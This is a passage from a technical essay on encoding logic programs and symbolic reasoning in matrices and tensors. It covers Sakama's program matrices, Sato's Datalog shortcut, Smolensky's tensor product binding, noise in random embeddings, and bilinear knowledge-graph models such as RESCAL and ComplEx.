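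When relations run in circles, a fixed point can contain false conclusions. Suppose one-way roads lead from town 1 to town 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 back to 1, and from town 4 to town 1. No road leads to town 4. Let R be the matrix of roads and T the matrix of which towns one can reach from which. The rules Reach(x, z) ← Road(x, z) and Reach(x, z) ← Road(x, y), Reach(y, z) give the equation

T = H(R + RT)

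The correct T has 1s in its first three columns and 0s in the fourth. But a matrix of all 1s also satisfies the equation. In that matrix, town 4 is reachable from town 1 because it is reachable from town 2, from town 2 because it is reachable from town 3, and from town 3 because it is reachable from town 1. This reasoning is circular, and no actual route leads to town 4.

Iteration avoids this error if T starts with only zeros, because each new 1 is then derived from facts found in earlier rounds. It reaches the solution with the fewest 1s. This solution represents exactly the facts that follow from the rules, a set logicians call the least model of the program.

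### A whole program in one matrix

Relation matrices encode each relation separately and do not encode the rules. In 2017, Sakama, Inoue and Sato published an encoding that represents the rules as an array of numbers. *Partial Evaluation of Logic Programs in Vector Spaces* (Sakama, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reformulated it so that one vector holds the truth values of all the statements and one matrix holds all the rules.

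The variables in the rules must first be replaced with constants, so that each entry of the vector stands for a complete statement such as Parent(Alice, Bob). The matrix has a row and a column for every statement. If a rule has m conditions, the row for its conclusion has 1/m in the column of each condition. A statement given as a fact has a 1 in its own column, which keeps it true after each multiplication. A threshold then turns entries of at least 1 into 1 and smaller entries into 0.

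Sakama and colleagues work through a program with four statements. The rules are p ← q; q ← p, r; and r ← s, and s is a fact. The program matrix has these rows:

- p: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- q: (½, 0, ½, 0)
- r: (0, 0, 0, 1)
- s: (0, 0, 0, 1)

The starting vector is (0, 0, 0, 1), because only s is true. The first multiplication gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which adds r. The second gives (0, ½, 1, 1), because only one of q's two conditions is true. The threshold turns ½ back into 0, so the vector stays at (0, 0, 1, 1). The least model therefore contains r and s, but not p and q, which depend on each other.

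This encoding computes "and" as a weighted sum with a threshold, whereas Domingos's encoding computes it as a product. One round is a linear map followed by a threshold, the same form as a single neural network layer with weights set by hand.

Rules that share a conclusion can interfere with each other if they are combined in one row. Suppose q follows from a and b together, and also from c and d together. A row with ½ in all four columns would reach 1 when only a and c were true, so q would wrongly follow from half of each rule's premises. Sakama and colleagues give each rule its own helper statement as its conclusion and then let q follow from either helper. The row for q has a 1 in each helper's column, so either helper is enough to make q true.

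The encoding is very general, but it becomes large because it needs a separate rule for each choice of values for the variables. Among n people, there are n² possible Parent statements and as many Ancestor statements. Each Ancestor statement is the conclusion of n + 1 variable-free rules, one from the first ancestor rule and one from the second for each choice of y. Adding a helper statement for each variable-free rule brings the total to n³ + 3n² statements. That is 54 for three people and about a billion for 1,000 people, whereas the relation matrix for Parent among 1,000 people has only a million entries. The program matrix is also specific to one family, while H(A + AP) works for any.

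Later papers vary the design. *Enhancing Linear Algebraic Computation of Logic Programs Using Sparse Representation* (2020) stores program matrices in a sparse form, which saves space because nearly all their entries are zero. *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024) uses two matrices. Each row of the first matrix records one rule's conditions, with separate columns for statements that must be false. The second matrix groups rules that share a conclusion.

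Program matrices can also be multiplied together in advance to combine several rounds into one. If no two rules share a conclusion, every row that is not all zeros adds up to 1, so multiplication replaces each statement's value with an average of its conditions' values. An average of numbers between 0 and 1 equals 1 only if all the numbers are 1, and the same is true of an average of averages. Applying the threshold only after the last multiplication therefore gives the same result as applying it after each one. If M is the program matrix, multiplying by M² and applying the threshold once is equivalent to two rounds, and k successive squarings give a matrix that covers 2^k rounds. This does not work for the helper rows, because two half-satisfied alternatives would add up to 1. Sakama and colleagues therefore leave these rows out of the squaring and add them back afterwards.

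The speed gains were mixed. On random programs with 200 statements and 20,000 rules, ordinary rule-by-rule inference took 6.4 seconds and the plain matrix method took 25.2. Leaving out the columns for helpers reduced this to 4.5 seconds. Adding repeated squaring cut the final inference to about half a second, but the squaring took nearly five minutes.

### Finding all chains with one threshold

The iterative method for the road network applies a threshold in every round. Sato (2016), in *A Linear Algebraic Approach to Datalog Evaluation*, shows how to find every chain with a single threshold at the end. The roads in R stay fixed, so R + RT is linear in the unknown T apart from a constant, and only H makes the equation T = H(R + RT) nonlinear. Sato drops H and multiplies by a small positive number ε instead:

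T = ε(R + RT)

The entries of T are no longer only 0 and 1, but one can now solve for T by ordinary algebra. Moving εRT to the left gives (I − εR)T = εR, where I is the identity matrix. Therefore

T = (I − εR)⁻¹ εR

To see why this finds the right pairs, one can substitute the right-hand side of T = ε(R + RT) for T again and again, which gives

T = εR + ε²R² + ε³R³ + ...

The entry of R^k in row i and column j counts the chains of k roads from town i to town j. None of the terms is negative, so they cannot cancel. An entry of T is therefore positive exactly when at least one chain exists, so a threshold at 0 gives the correct answer.

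ε must be small enough for the sum to converge, because circular roads create infinitely many chains. Sato recommends ε = 1/(1 + d), where d is the largest number of links leaving any one object. Each row of εR then sums to at most d/(1 + d), which is less than 1, so longer chains contribute less and less.

Sato's own example has the same links as the four towns. One road leaves each town, so d = 1 and ε = ½. The chains from town 1 to town 2 have 1, 4, 7 and so on roads, because a chain can go round the circle any number of times. Their contributions add up to ½ + 1/16 + 1/128 + ... = 4/7. The first row is (1/7, 4/7, 2/7, 0), and the threshold turns it into (1, 1, 1, 0), where the last entry is correctly 0 because town 4 can't be reached from town 1.

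The shortcut is consistent with the earlier result that a linear map cannot join two facts. The equation is linear in T, but its solution contains R², R³ and all higher powers of R, so it is not linear in R. The method also still applies a threshold at the end.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A single chain of k links may contribute only ε^k, and even with ε = ½, a chain of 1,100 links contributes only 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰. This is below the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format, so a computer would store 0 and lose the conclusion. Sato compared the method with a standard algorithm on random relations among up to 1,000 objects, and the results agreed. However, connected objects in a random relation are usually only a few links apart, so this was a weak test for this rounding problem.

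Whether the method is faster than symbolic logic programming depends on how many of the possible links are present. Sato compared it with four established symbolic systems on 1,000 objects. The method took about 0.1 seconds regardless of the number of links. The symbolic systems took between 138 and 1,073 seconds when every possible link was present, but all four finished too quickly to register in the published timings when one in 10,000 was present. The biblical family data contain about four in every 10,000 possible parent links, which is close to the range where the symbolic systems were faster.

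Symbolic systems are not always faster on sparse data, though, because speed also depends heavily on the implementation. Sato's method took about eight minutes on a network of 23,166 objects with 91,500 links, while plain iteration with matrices took about five hours. *Boolean Matrix Logic Programming* (Ai and Muggleton, 2024) evaluates Datalog programs with matrices of 0s and 1s. On programs with millions of facts, its method was 30 times faster than general-purpose systems and 9 times faster than specialised ones.

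Sato extends the shortcut to a wider class of rules with two-place predicates, as long as no rule has more than one premise that depends on the rule's conclusion. In one example, two people are in the same generation if they are the same person or have children in the same generation. This gives the equation T = ε(I + PTPᵀ), where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. Inverting an N × N matrix is not enough to solve this equation, but control engineers have efficient methods for it.

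The shortcut does not work for every rule. The ancestor relation also follows from the rule Ancestor(x, z) ← Ancestor(x, y), Ancestor(y, z), which uses the unknown relation twice, so the equation contains T². Sato knows of no ready-made method for solving such an equation at a useful size, but iteration still works.

"Not" is computed by subtracting an entry from 1, and the threshold must be applied before the subtraction. In the road example, the entry for towns 1 and 2 is 4/7, so subtracting first leaves 3/7. This is positive, so a later threshold at 0 would wrongly count "town 2 is not reachable from town 1" as true. A single threshold at the end is enough only when the rules contain no "not", which excludes rules with "for all" because it contains two.

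### Which inferences need many steps

Finding chains takes surprisingly few rounds if each round multiplies the matrix by itself:

new A = H(A + AA)

If A already covers chains of up to k links, the new A covers chains of up to 2k. Seven rounds would therefore be enough for the biblical family data, instead of 74, and 20 would be enough for any relation among a million objects. Many processors can also share the work of each matrix product efficiently, because they can multiply all the pairs of entries at the same time and then add the results in pairs. With enough processors, the total number of steps grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of objects.

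Inference with arbitrary rules does not seem to allow such a shortcut. Horn rules have any number of conditions, a single conclusion and no "not". When they contain no variables, Dowling and Gallier's 1984 algorithm finds everything that follows from them in time proportional to their total length. The problem is therefore easy for a computer that works step by step, but it is also P-complete, meaning that every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time translates easily into it.

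Boolean circuits show why. Each wire in the circuit receives two statements, one for "this wire carries 1" and one for "this wire carries 0". An "and" gate with inputs u and v and output w becomes three rules:

w is 1 ← u is 1, v is 1

w is 0 ← u is 0

w is 0 ← v is 0

An "or" gate works the same way with 0 and 1 exchanged, and a "not" gate swaps the two statements. Horn inference can therefore evaluate any circuit, including very deep ones in which each gate depends on the output of the one before it. If Horn inference could always be done in a small number of parallel steps, as finding chains can, then so could every polynomial-time computation, which complexity theorists do not expect.

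The difficulty comes from mixing "and" with "or". Sakama and colleagues can square a program matrix freely when every statement has only one rule, and the program so contains only "and". Finding chains in a fixed network involves only "or", because a town is reachable if any one of its predecessors is. General Horn programs alternate between the two. In Sakama and colleagues' encoding, a program with m statements may need up to m + 1 rounds, so we should not expect a network with a fixed number of layers to handle Horn programs of every size.

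Variables can increase the computation required. Shah and Zadrozny describe Datalog as decidable in polynomial time, which is correct if the rules stay fixed while the number of facts grows. But a predicate with k places has n^k possible facts about n objects. With ten objects, a ten-place predicate has ten billion possible facts, so programs whose predicates have more and more places can take exponential time.

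A program with function symbols may not have a finite matrix. If "mother of" is a function that applies to anyone, then starting from Alice it produces mother(Alice), mother(mother(Alice)) and so on, and a one-hot encoding would need an entry for each of these infinitely many names. Given Human(Alice), the rule Human(mother(x)) ← Human(x) adds a new fact every round, so it does not reach a fixed point in finitely many rounds.

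Programming languages such as Prolog handle function symbols by unification, which finds values for the variables that make two expressions identical. For example, unification matches mother(x) with mother(mother(Alice)) by setting x to mother(Alice). Domingos acknowledges that tensor logic would need to implement unification to handle functions as Prolog does. He also argues that tensor logic can express any computation because it can express recurrent neural networks, which Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1995 can perform any computation. Their proof relies on numbers with unlimited precision, so it shows that unification is possible in principle but does not give a practical way to do it with matrices.

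Church and Turing proved that no method can decide validity in full predicate logic. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it will run forever on some invalid ones. Testing a formula on matrices cannot replace the search, because matrices describe only finite domains. For example, one formula states that if a relation is transitive and never relates an object to itself, then some object is not related to any other. This holds in every finite domain, so no relation matrix is a counterexample. But the formula is not valid, because "less than" on the whole numbers meets both conditions, and every whole number is less than some other.

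## Binding symbols to roles with tensor products

Relation matrices represent objects as one-hot vectors. Most networks instead represent objects as overlapping patterns of numbers and have to combine several in one vector, where their order is easily lost. For example, if John is (0.6, 0.8) and Mary is (0.8, −0.6), their sum is (1.4, 0.2) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Binding preserves this distinction by recording which item fills which role.

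### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made binding central to their case against neural networks as models of the mind. They argue that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they call this property of thought systematicity. Someone who memorises a phrase book lacks it, because they can learn any one phrase without learning the others. Their explanation for systematicity is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.

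A network can distinguish the two thoughts by using one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "John as the loved". But these units are no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle", so a network could have all the units for one thought and lack those for the other.

The argument extends to inference. Anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q". If each premise has its own unit, a network can make one of these inferences without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that one can build a network that makes both. They object that nothing in the design of networks guarantees both, so a single network that makes both does not refute them. They also accept that a network could implement a symbolic system, but they think the symbolic system would then explain the systematicity.

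### Fillers and roles

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) began as a response to this argument. Its encoding, the tensor product representation, assigns a vector to each item, called a filler, and a vector to each role. Binding a filler f to a role r means multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. The result, f ⊗ r, is a matrix with f_i r_j in row i and column j. A sentence is represented as the sum of the matrices for its bindings.

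Suppose the role of lover is (0.8, 0.6) and the role of loved is (0.6, −0.8). "John loves Mary" is then the sum of two matrices:

- John ⊗ lover has the rows (0.48, 0.36) and (0.64, 0.48).
- Mary ⊗ loved has the rows (0.48, −0.64) and (−0.36, 0.48).

The sum has the rows (0.96, −0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). For "Mary loves John", the same procedure gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), so the encoding distinguishes the two sentences.

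Multiplying a sentence's matrix by a role's vector recovers the filler, a step called unbinding. For "John loves Mary" and the role of lover, the calculation is

(0.96·0.8 − 0.28·0.6, 0.28·0.8 + 0.96·0.6) = (0.6, 0.8)

which is exactly John. This works because the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. The dot product of lover with itself is 1, which keeps John, and its dot product with loved is 0, which removes Mary.

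Roles do not have to be perpendicular. If lover were (1, 0) and loved were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by lover would give John plus 0.6 times Mary. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead would give exactly John, because this vector's dot product is 1 with lover and 0 with loved. Every role has such an unbinding vector as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires the vectors to have at least as many entries as there are roles.

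A system that can bind any filler to any role, and that has vectors for John, Mary, lover and loved, can encode both sentences, so the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe cannot arise. But a network doesn't have to use this encoding. It could instead have a separate unit for "John as the lover". Smolensky thus shows that a network can be designed to be systematic, which is weaker than showing that all networks must be. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks bind in this way or behave as if they did.

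### The objection that the parts are absent

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published in 1990) reject Smolensky's answer in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. Aydede (1997) quotes their definition of a classical constituent in *Language of Thought*. One expression is a constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where "tokened" means physically present. The written sentence "Mary loves John" contains the word "John", but the matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) contains neither of John's numbers, 0.6 and 0.8. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the parts of a tensor product cannot explain how the mind processes the whole, because parts that are not there cannot cause anything.

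Defenders of networks reply that a process can be sensitive to structure without the parts being present. In unbinding, for example, replacing John with another lover changes the result of multiplying by the lover vector, but replacing the person loved does not. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin support their claim mainly by asking how else structure could affect a process. Aydede treats it as an open empirical question whether networks can handle structure this way well enough to explain thought. If they can, Aydede argues, they are symbolic systems of a new kind, because the theory of a language of thought does not depend on how its symbols are physically realised.

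Neither side changed its position. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, partly answered a 67-page reply by Smolensky, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that the solution still did not work. The dispute is about what explains human thought and does not affect whether the matrices give the right conclusions, which one can check by calculation.

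### Storing whole facts

Smolensky's sums of bindings work for a single sentence but can be ambiguous when sentences are combined. "John loves Mary" and "Bob loves Sue" together bind John and Bob to the role of lover, and Mary and Sue to the role of loved. "John loves Sue" and "Bob loves Mary" produce the same four bindings, so both pairs of sentences have the same sum. Smolensky points out the same problem with strings of letters, where "ax" and "by" have the same sum as "ay" and "bx".

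A store of facts therefore has to bind together the parts of each fact. Smolensky and colleagues, in their 2016 theory of inference, take the tensor product of the vectors in each fact and add up the results. If there is only one relation, its vector can be left out, and "the apple is with John" becomes apple ⊗ john. With one-hot vectors, this product is a matrix with a single 1, in the apple's row and John's column, and the whole store is an ordinary relation matrix. Other perpendicular unit vectors give the same relation matrix in different coordinates. If E is the matrix whose rows are the objects' vectors and R is the relation matrix, the store is EᵀRE.

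The full version adds vectors for the relation and the time, so that "the apple is with John at time 1" becomes

at ⊗ apple ⊗ john ⊗ t₁

Contracting the store with the vectors for "at", the apple and t₁ gives the vector for John. Every fact that differs in any of those three positions contributes nothing, because the dot product in that position is 0.

### The number of premises sets the degree

The persistence rule, which keeps things where they are from one moment to the next, has two premises in logical notation. One states that x is at y at time t, and the other that time t′ comes directly after t. The order of the times never changes, so Smolensky and colleagues build it into the rule as a matrix that turns each time's vector into the next. Only the premise about location still has to come from the store. If B is the store, the rule becomes

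new B = (I + P)B

The identity matrix I keeps the old facts. For every x and y, the matrix P measures how strongly the store contains "x is at y" for the previous moment and adds the same fact, with equal strength, for the current moment.

The transitivity rule takes the store as input twice. Leaving out the relation and the time, the store for the apple with John in the kitchen is

B = apple ⊗ john + john ⊗ kitchen

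Multiplying B by itself gives four terms. In three of them the inner vectors are perpendicular, so the terms vanish. The fourth is

(apple ⊗ john)(john ⊗ kitchen) = (john · john)(apple ⊗ kitchen) = apple ⊗ kitchen

The new store is B + BB, where BB is the bilinear operation XY with the current store B as both X and Y. The new store contains the conclusion that the apple is in the kitchen.

In general, a rule that takes m facts from the changing store uses m copies of the store, so its conclusions have degree m in the store. Premises that never change do not add to the degree. For example, finding ancestors with the product AP is linear in A if the parent matrix P is fixed, but has degree two if P can also change. A rule with three changing premises can also run as two bilinear steps if the store keeps the intermediate result.

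Questions follow the same pattern. Answering "Where was the apple before the kitchen?" requires three facts from the store: the apple was in the kitchen at time t, it was at an unknown place x at time u, and u came directly before t. Smolensky and colleagues contract three copies of the store to find x. They note that the fixed matrix for time can replace one copy, which leaves two.

Multiplication and addition are not enough to solve two problems. The first is dropping facts that are no longer true. When John goes from the office to the kitchen, the persistence matrix as written also carries forward the fact that he is in the office. The paper's worked example omits this conclusion. To avoid it, the rule would have to check that John has not moved, and this second changing premise would make the rule bilinear.

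The second problem is that a fact gains weight each time it is derived. Suppose John stays in the kitchen with the apple another moment. Persistence carries "the apple is in the kitchen" forward, and transitivity derives it again, so the fact now has weight 2. The system records that John has dropped the apple by subtracting "the apple is with John", which removes that fact only if its weight is exactly 1. A threshold after each step would solve this, as it did when Ann was counted twice as Dan's aunt, but the 2016 theory has none. In the 1990 paper, Smolensky mentions a variant with logical addition, in which 1 + 1 = 1.

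### Perfect scores from a hand-built system

In *Reasoning in Vector Space* (2015), Lee, He and colleagues tested a simplified version of the theory on bAbI, a set of twenty categories of short artificial stories with questions, created by researchers at Facebook. In a typical story, Mary gets the football and then travels to the garden, and the question is where the football is. The system stores football ⊗ mary and mary ⊗ garden, and multiplying them gives football ⊗ garden.

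The system answered every test question correctly in eighteen of the twenty categories. It scored 99.8% on questions about who gave what to whom, where the answer key contained errors, and 99.5% on a category where the evidence was ambiguous. Lee and colleagues list the best earlier results for the two hardest categories as 72% for relative positions and 36% for finding a path between rooms.

These figures do not show that a network learned to reason, because people designed nearly every part of the system:

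- A standard parser and hand-written translations turned each sentence into a statement that one thing belongs to another.
- Each type of question had its own list of inference steps. To find the football, for instance, the system multiplies every stored statement by the football's vector and picks the most recent one whose result has a length of about 1. This choice is not a linear operation.
- For paths, the matrices for north and south are inverses of each other, so that going north and then south leads back to the start. For relative positions, a direction's matrix equals its own square, because something below a thing that is below the table is simply below the table.

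Training did not use the answers to adjust any numbers. Smolensky and colleagues say the scores are not directly comparable with those of trained networks. Learning the same skills took a lot of data. Lee and colleagues report that a trained network called Neural Reasoner scored 17.3% on finding paths after 1,000 training examples and 87.0% after 10,000.

We also can't learn much about the difficulty of logic from the bAbI results. Lee and colleagues found that most of the categories involve only one relation and can be solved by chaining facts together. They warn that it could be dangerous to judge a network's abilities by its bAbI scores alone.

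A matrix product doesn't guarantee a valid inference either. One category requires generalisations, such as the colour of lions. "Lily is a lion" is stored as lion ⊗ lily, and "Lily is green" as lily ⊗ green. Their product is lion ⊗ green, or "lions are green". The algebra is the same as for the football, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what the vectors stand for, and one green lion does not prove that all lions are green.

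### What exact binding costs

Each extra part of a fact multiplies the size of the store by d, the number of entries in each symbol's vector. A fact with a relation, two objects and a time therefore needs d⁴ numbers, or 100 million when d = 100. (Smolensky and colleagues mistakenly give the figure as 4d, which would be only 400.) Exact unbinding requires d to be at least the number of symbols, so a thousand symbols need a store with at least 10¹² entries. The store is the same size however many facts it holds, which wastes space if there are only a few. A sentence inside another sentence, as in "Bob thinks that John loves Mary", adds further indices.

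One way to save space is to compress each binding. In the bAbI system, Mary's journey to the garden from the kitchen involves three items, but Lee and colleagues combine the two places into a single vector with d entries:

garden ∘ kitchen = R₀ garden + R₁ kitchen

R₀ and R₁ are two fixed matrices, one for the role of destination and one for the role of origin. The fact mary ⊗ (garden ∘ kitchen) has d² entries instead of d³. Smolensky and colleagues show that both places can be recovered exactly if d is at least twice the number of items and the matrices are suitably chosen. But the compressed vector garden ∘ kitchen is a sum of one part for each place, so if we add two journeys by the same person, we can no longer tell which origin belongs to which destination.

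Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate developed in the 1990s, keep the products but add them together in groups. Binding two vectors with three entries each gives nine products, and Plate's method adds them up three at a time:

(a₀, a₁, a₂) ⊛ (b₀, b₁, b₂) = (a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂, a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀)

The result has as many entries as each input, so the vector for a fact stays the same size however many parts the fact has, even if some of those parts are other facts. Binding is still bilinear. Unbinding usually gives the right vector plus noise, so the system has to compare the result with a list of known vectors and choose the closest. The operation also gives the same result in either order, so the system has to bind John to a role such as lover, because binding John directly to Mary would not record who loves whom.

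### Random embeddings and their noise

Domingos compresses the objects' vectors themselves by giving each object a random vector of length 1 with D entries, where D can be much smaller than the number of objects. The vectors are then only nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√D.

A set of objects is represented by the sum of its members' vectors. The dot product of an object's vector with this sum is about 1 if the object is in the set and about 0 if it isn't. The values are approximate because each other member contributes a small random amount. With N members, these amounts add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √(N/D). Domingos therefore counts an object as a member if the dot product is above ½.

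Suppose there are a million objects and a set has 100 members. With D = 10,000, the noise has a standard deviation of √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so the cut-off is five standard deviations above 0. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a non-member has about a three in ten million chance of exceeding the cut-off. Testing all million objects would give 0.3 false members on average. One-hot vectors would give no false members, but they would need a million entries.

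With D = 2,500, the noise doubles to 0.2, and the cut-off is only 2.5 standard deviations away. The chance of an error rises to about 0.6%, which among a million objects produces about 6,200 false members, 62 times the number of real ones. The right size for D depends on how many questions the system has to answer, as well as on how many items it stores.

Relations are more forgiving. A relation is a sum of products such as john ⊗ mary, and it has D² entries. When one asks whether Ann loves Bob, a stored pair that includes Ann as the lover or Bob as the loved adds noise with a variance of about 1/D. Any other pair is wrong in both places and adds only about 1/D². If s of the N stored pairs share a place with the question, the standard deviation is about

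√(s/D + (N − s)/D²)

With D = 1,000, 10,000 stored pairs and s = 10, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.14. The formula for sets would give more than 3. Most of the noise comes from objects that appear in many pairs. If Bob were the person loved in 1,000 of the pairs, the standard deviation would be about 1, and the answers to questions about Bob would be nearly useless.

Applying rules adds more noise. In the aunt rule, the matrix product joins every sister fact to every parent fact, weighted by the dot product of the vectors for the sister's sibling and the parent. With exact vectors, the weight is 0 unless these are the same person. With random vectors, mismatched people also get small weights, which leave traces of false conclusions that later rules use as premises. Domingos suggests extracting the conclusions at regular intervals, if necessary after every rule, then applying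 a threshold and embedding them again. This stops errors from building up as long as the threshold removes all of them. But extracting a whole relation means testing every pair of objects, which is a trillion pairs for a million objects.

### Whether zero temperature makes the reasoning deductive

Learned embeddings, unlike random ones, can place similar objects close together. Facts about one object then partly carry over to the others, which Domingos describes as a form of reasoning by analogy. To control how much carries over, Domingos applies a sigmoid with a temperature T to the result of each equation:

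σ(x, T) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/T))

According to Domingos, setting T to 0 makes the reasoning "purely deductive" because it effectively turns the table of similarities between objects into the identity matrix, so each object is similar only to itself.

The formula as printed does not have this effect. As T approaches 0, the sigmoid becomes a threshold at 0, so it sends every positive number to 1, however small. Suppose two unrelated objects have a dot product of 0.03, which should map to 0. The sigmoid gives 0.57 at T = 0.1, 0.95 at T = 0.01 and practically 1 at T = 0.001, so lowering the temperature increases the error. Among random vectors, about half of the dot products between different objects are positive, so about half of the entries that should be 0 become 1. In the example with a million objects and D = 10,000, about 500,000 objects would count as members of a set of 100.

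Exactly perpendicular vectors do not help, because σ(0, T) is ½ at every positive temperature. The threshold at 0 worked for one-hot vectors because it counted exactly 0 as false.

Moving the cut-off to ½, as Domingos does for sets, fixes the random case. The sigmoid becomes 1/(1 + e^(−(x − ½)/T)), which at low temperatures maps 0.03 to almost 0 and 1 to almost 1. The expected number of false members falls from 500,000 back to 0.3.

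For learned embeddings, even this may not be enough. Suppose John and Chris are the only recorded mathematicians, and Tom's vector has a dot product of 0.4 with each of theirs. Each similarity is below the cut-off, but their sum, 0.8, is above it, so the system concludes that Tom is a mathematician even though no rule or fact supports this. A higher cut-off would exclude Tom, but it could also exclude a real mathematician if noise had lowered their score to 0.8. Zero temperature gives purely deductive results only if every true statement scores above the cut-off and every false one scores below it. That depends on the embeddings and the stored facts, which the temperature does not change.

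Another option is to apply the threshold to each similarity before adding them up. If the threshold is higher than the similarity of any two different objects, the table of similarities becomes the identity matrix, and the reasoning is exact. But this amounts to using one-hot vectors again, with a row and a column for every object, and the learned similarities no longer affect any conclusion.

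## Which rules low-dimensional relation matrices can express

One-hot vectors allow exact reasoning but need an entry for every object, and random embeddings are shorter but noisy. A third approach learns a short vector for each object and a matrix for each relation. Most work on this approach concerns knowledge graphs, large collections of facts with two-place relations. Freebase, for example, contains billions of facts about millions of people, places and things, but it still lacks many true facts, which the learned vectors are meant to help predict.

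### Scoring a fact

RESCAL, which Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel introduced in 2011, gives each object a vector with d entries and each relation a matrix with d rows and d columns. The score of the fact R(a, b) is

aᵀM_R b = Σ_i Σ_j a_i (M_R)_ij b_j

where a and b are the vectors of the two objects. A fact counts as true if its score reaches a cut-off λ_R. The score is bilinear in a and b, so researchers call RESCAL and its relatives bilinear models. With one-hot vectors, the score is simply the entry in a's row and b's column. The exact relation matrices are therefore the special case in which d equals the number of objects.

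When d = 100, a full relation matrix has 10,000 entries. *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) keeps only the diagonal, which leaves 100. Its model, DistMult, computes the score as Σ_i a_i r_i b_i, where r is the diagonal. Swapping a and b does not change the sum, so Parent(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Alice) always get the same score. DistMult can represent a symmetric relation such as "is a sibling of", but not parenthood.

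ComplEx, a model from 2016, keeps the relation matrix diagonal but uses vectors of complex numbers, which have the form x + yi with i² = −1. *A Non-commutative Bilinear Model for Answering Path Queries in Knowledge Graphs* (Hayashi and Shimbo, 2019) gives its score as the real part of Σ_k a_k r_k b̄_k, where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Because of this reversal, R(a, b) and R(b, a) can have different scores. For example, if each vector has a single entry, with a = 1, b = i and r = i, the score of R(a, b) is 1·i·(−i) = 1, while the score of R(b, a) is i·i·1 = −1.

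### Why diagonal matrices lose the order of relations

With exact relation matrices, chaining two relations means multiplying their matrices and applying a threshold. Bilinear models also chain relations by multiplying their matrices. If M_mother represents the relation from a person to their mother and M_brother the relation from a person to their brother, the score for "c is a's mother's brother" is aᵀM_mother M_brother c.

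Diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry, so their order makes no difference. If the diagonals are (2, 3) and (5, 1), the product has the diagonal (10, 3) in either order. DistMult uses diagonal matrices, so it gives "mother's brother", an uncle, the same matrix as "brother's mother", who is usually one's own mother. ComplEx has the same problem. With full matrices, the order can matter. For instance, if M_mother has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and M_brother has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), then M_mother M_brother equals M_mother, but M_brother M_mother contains only zeros.

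Hayashi and Shimbo give an example of two paths that use the same three relations in different orders. The first goes from William to his father, then to the father's brother, then to that brother's child, and reaches a cousin, Beatrice. The second goes from William to his brother, then to the brother's father, then to the father's child, and reaches a sibling or William himself. A model with diagonal matrices scores both paths identically. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, full matrices were better than diagonal ones for finding rules with three premises, but diagonal ones were better at predicting single missing facts in Freebase.

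Even full matrices represent a chain of relations correctly only under extra conditions. Yang and colleagues assume that a relation's matrix turns the subject's vector into the object's, so if aᵀM₁ ≈ bᵀ and bᵀM₂ ≈ cᵀ, then aᵀM₁M₂ ≈ cᵀ. They acknowledge that trained vectors may not satisfy this assumption. It cannot hold exactly for a parent of two children with different vectors, because one matrix cannot turn the parent's vector into both.

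A weaker condition allows for several children. The score of a chain should add up the contributions of everyone who could be the person in the middle:

Σ_b (aᵀM₁b)(bᵀM₂c) = aᵀM₁ (Σ_b bbᵀ) M₂c

This equals aᵀM₁M₂c if the matrix in brackets, summed over all objects, is the identity. One-hot vectors meet this condition, but RESCAL's definition doesn't require learned vectors to meet it.

### How many dimensions it takes to store facts

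Wang, Gemulla and Li (2017), in *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models*, examine a more basic ability than expressing rules, which is storing any given set of facts. They require only that true facts score higher than false ones. For N objects, RESCAL can do this with N dimensions by using one-hot vectors, and ComplEx can do it with N dimensions for each relation. DistMult cannot do it with any number of dimensions, because it gives a fact and its reverse the same score. The paper also proves that no bilinear model with fewer than N/32 dimensions can store every possible relation among N objects.

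This lower bound concerns the worst relations, and a family tree is much easier. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, apply a construction from 1985 that needs few dimensions if each subject has few objects. Number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give person t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). The dot product of this vector with a list of five coefficients is the value of a polynomial at t. If Bob's children are persons 3 and 8, his coefficients can be those of

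½ − (t − 3)²(t − 8)²

which is ½ at 3 and 8 and negative at every other whole number. With a cut-off at 0, five dimensions are therefore enough for a family of any size, as long as nobody has more than two children. If the limit is c children, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough.

RESCAL uses the same vector for a person as the subject and as the object of a fact. For a single relation, this only doubles the required length, because each vector contains both the powers and the coefficients, and the matrix pairs each coefficient with the right power. For K relations, Badreddine and colleagues report that the shortest length guaranteed to suffice for RESCAL and ComplEx is up to 2K times the known minimum, and that the true requirement could be anywhere in between.

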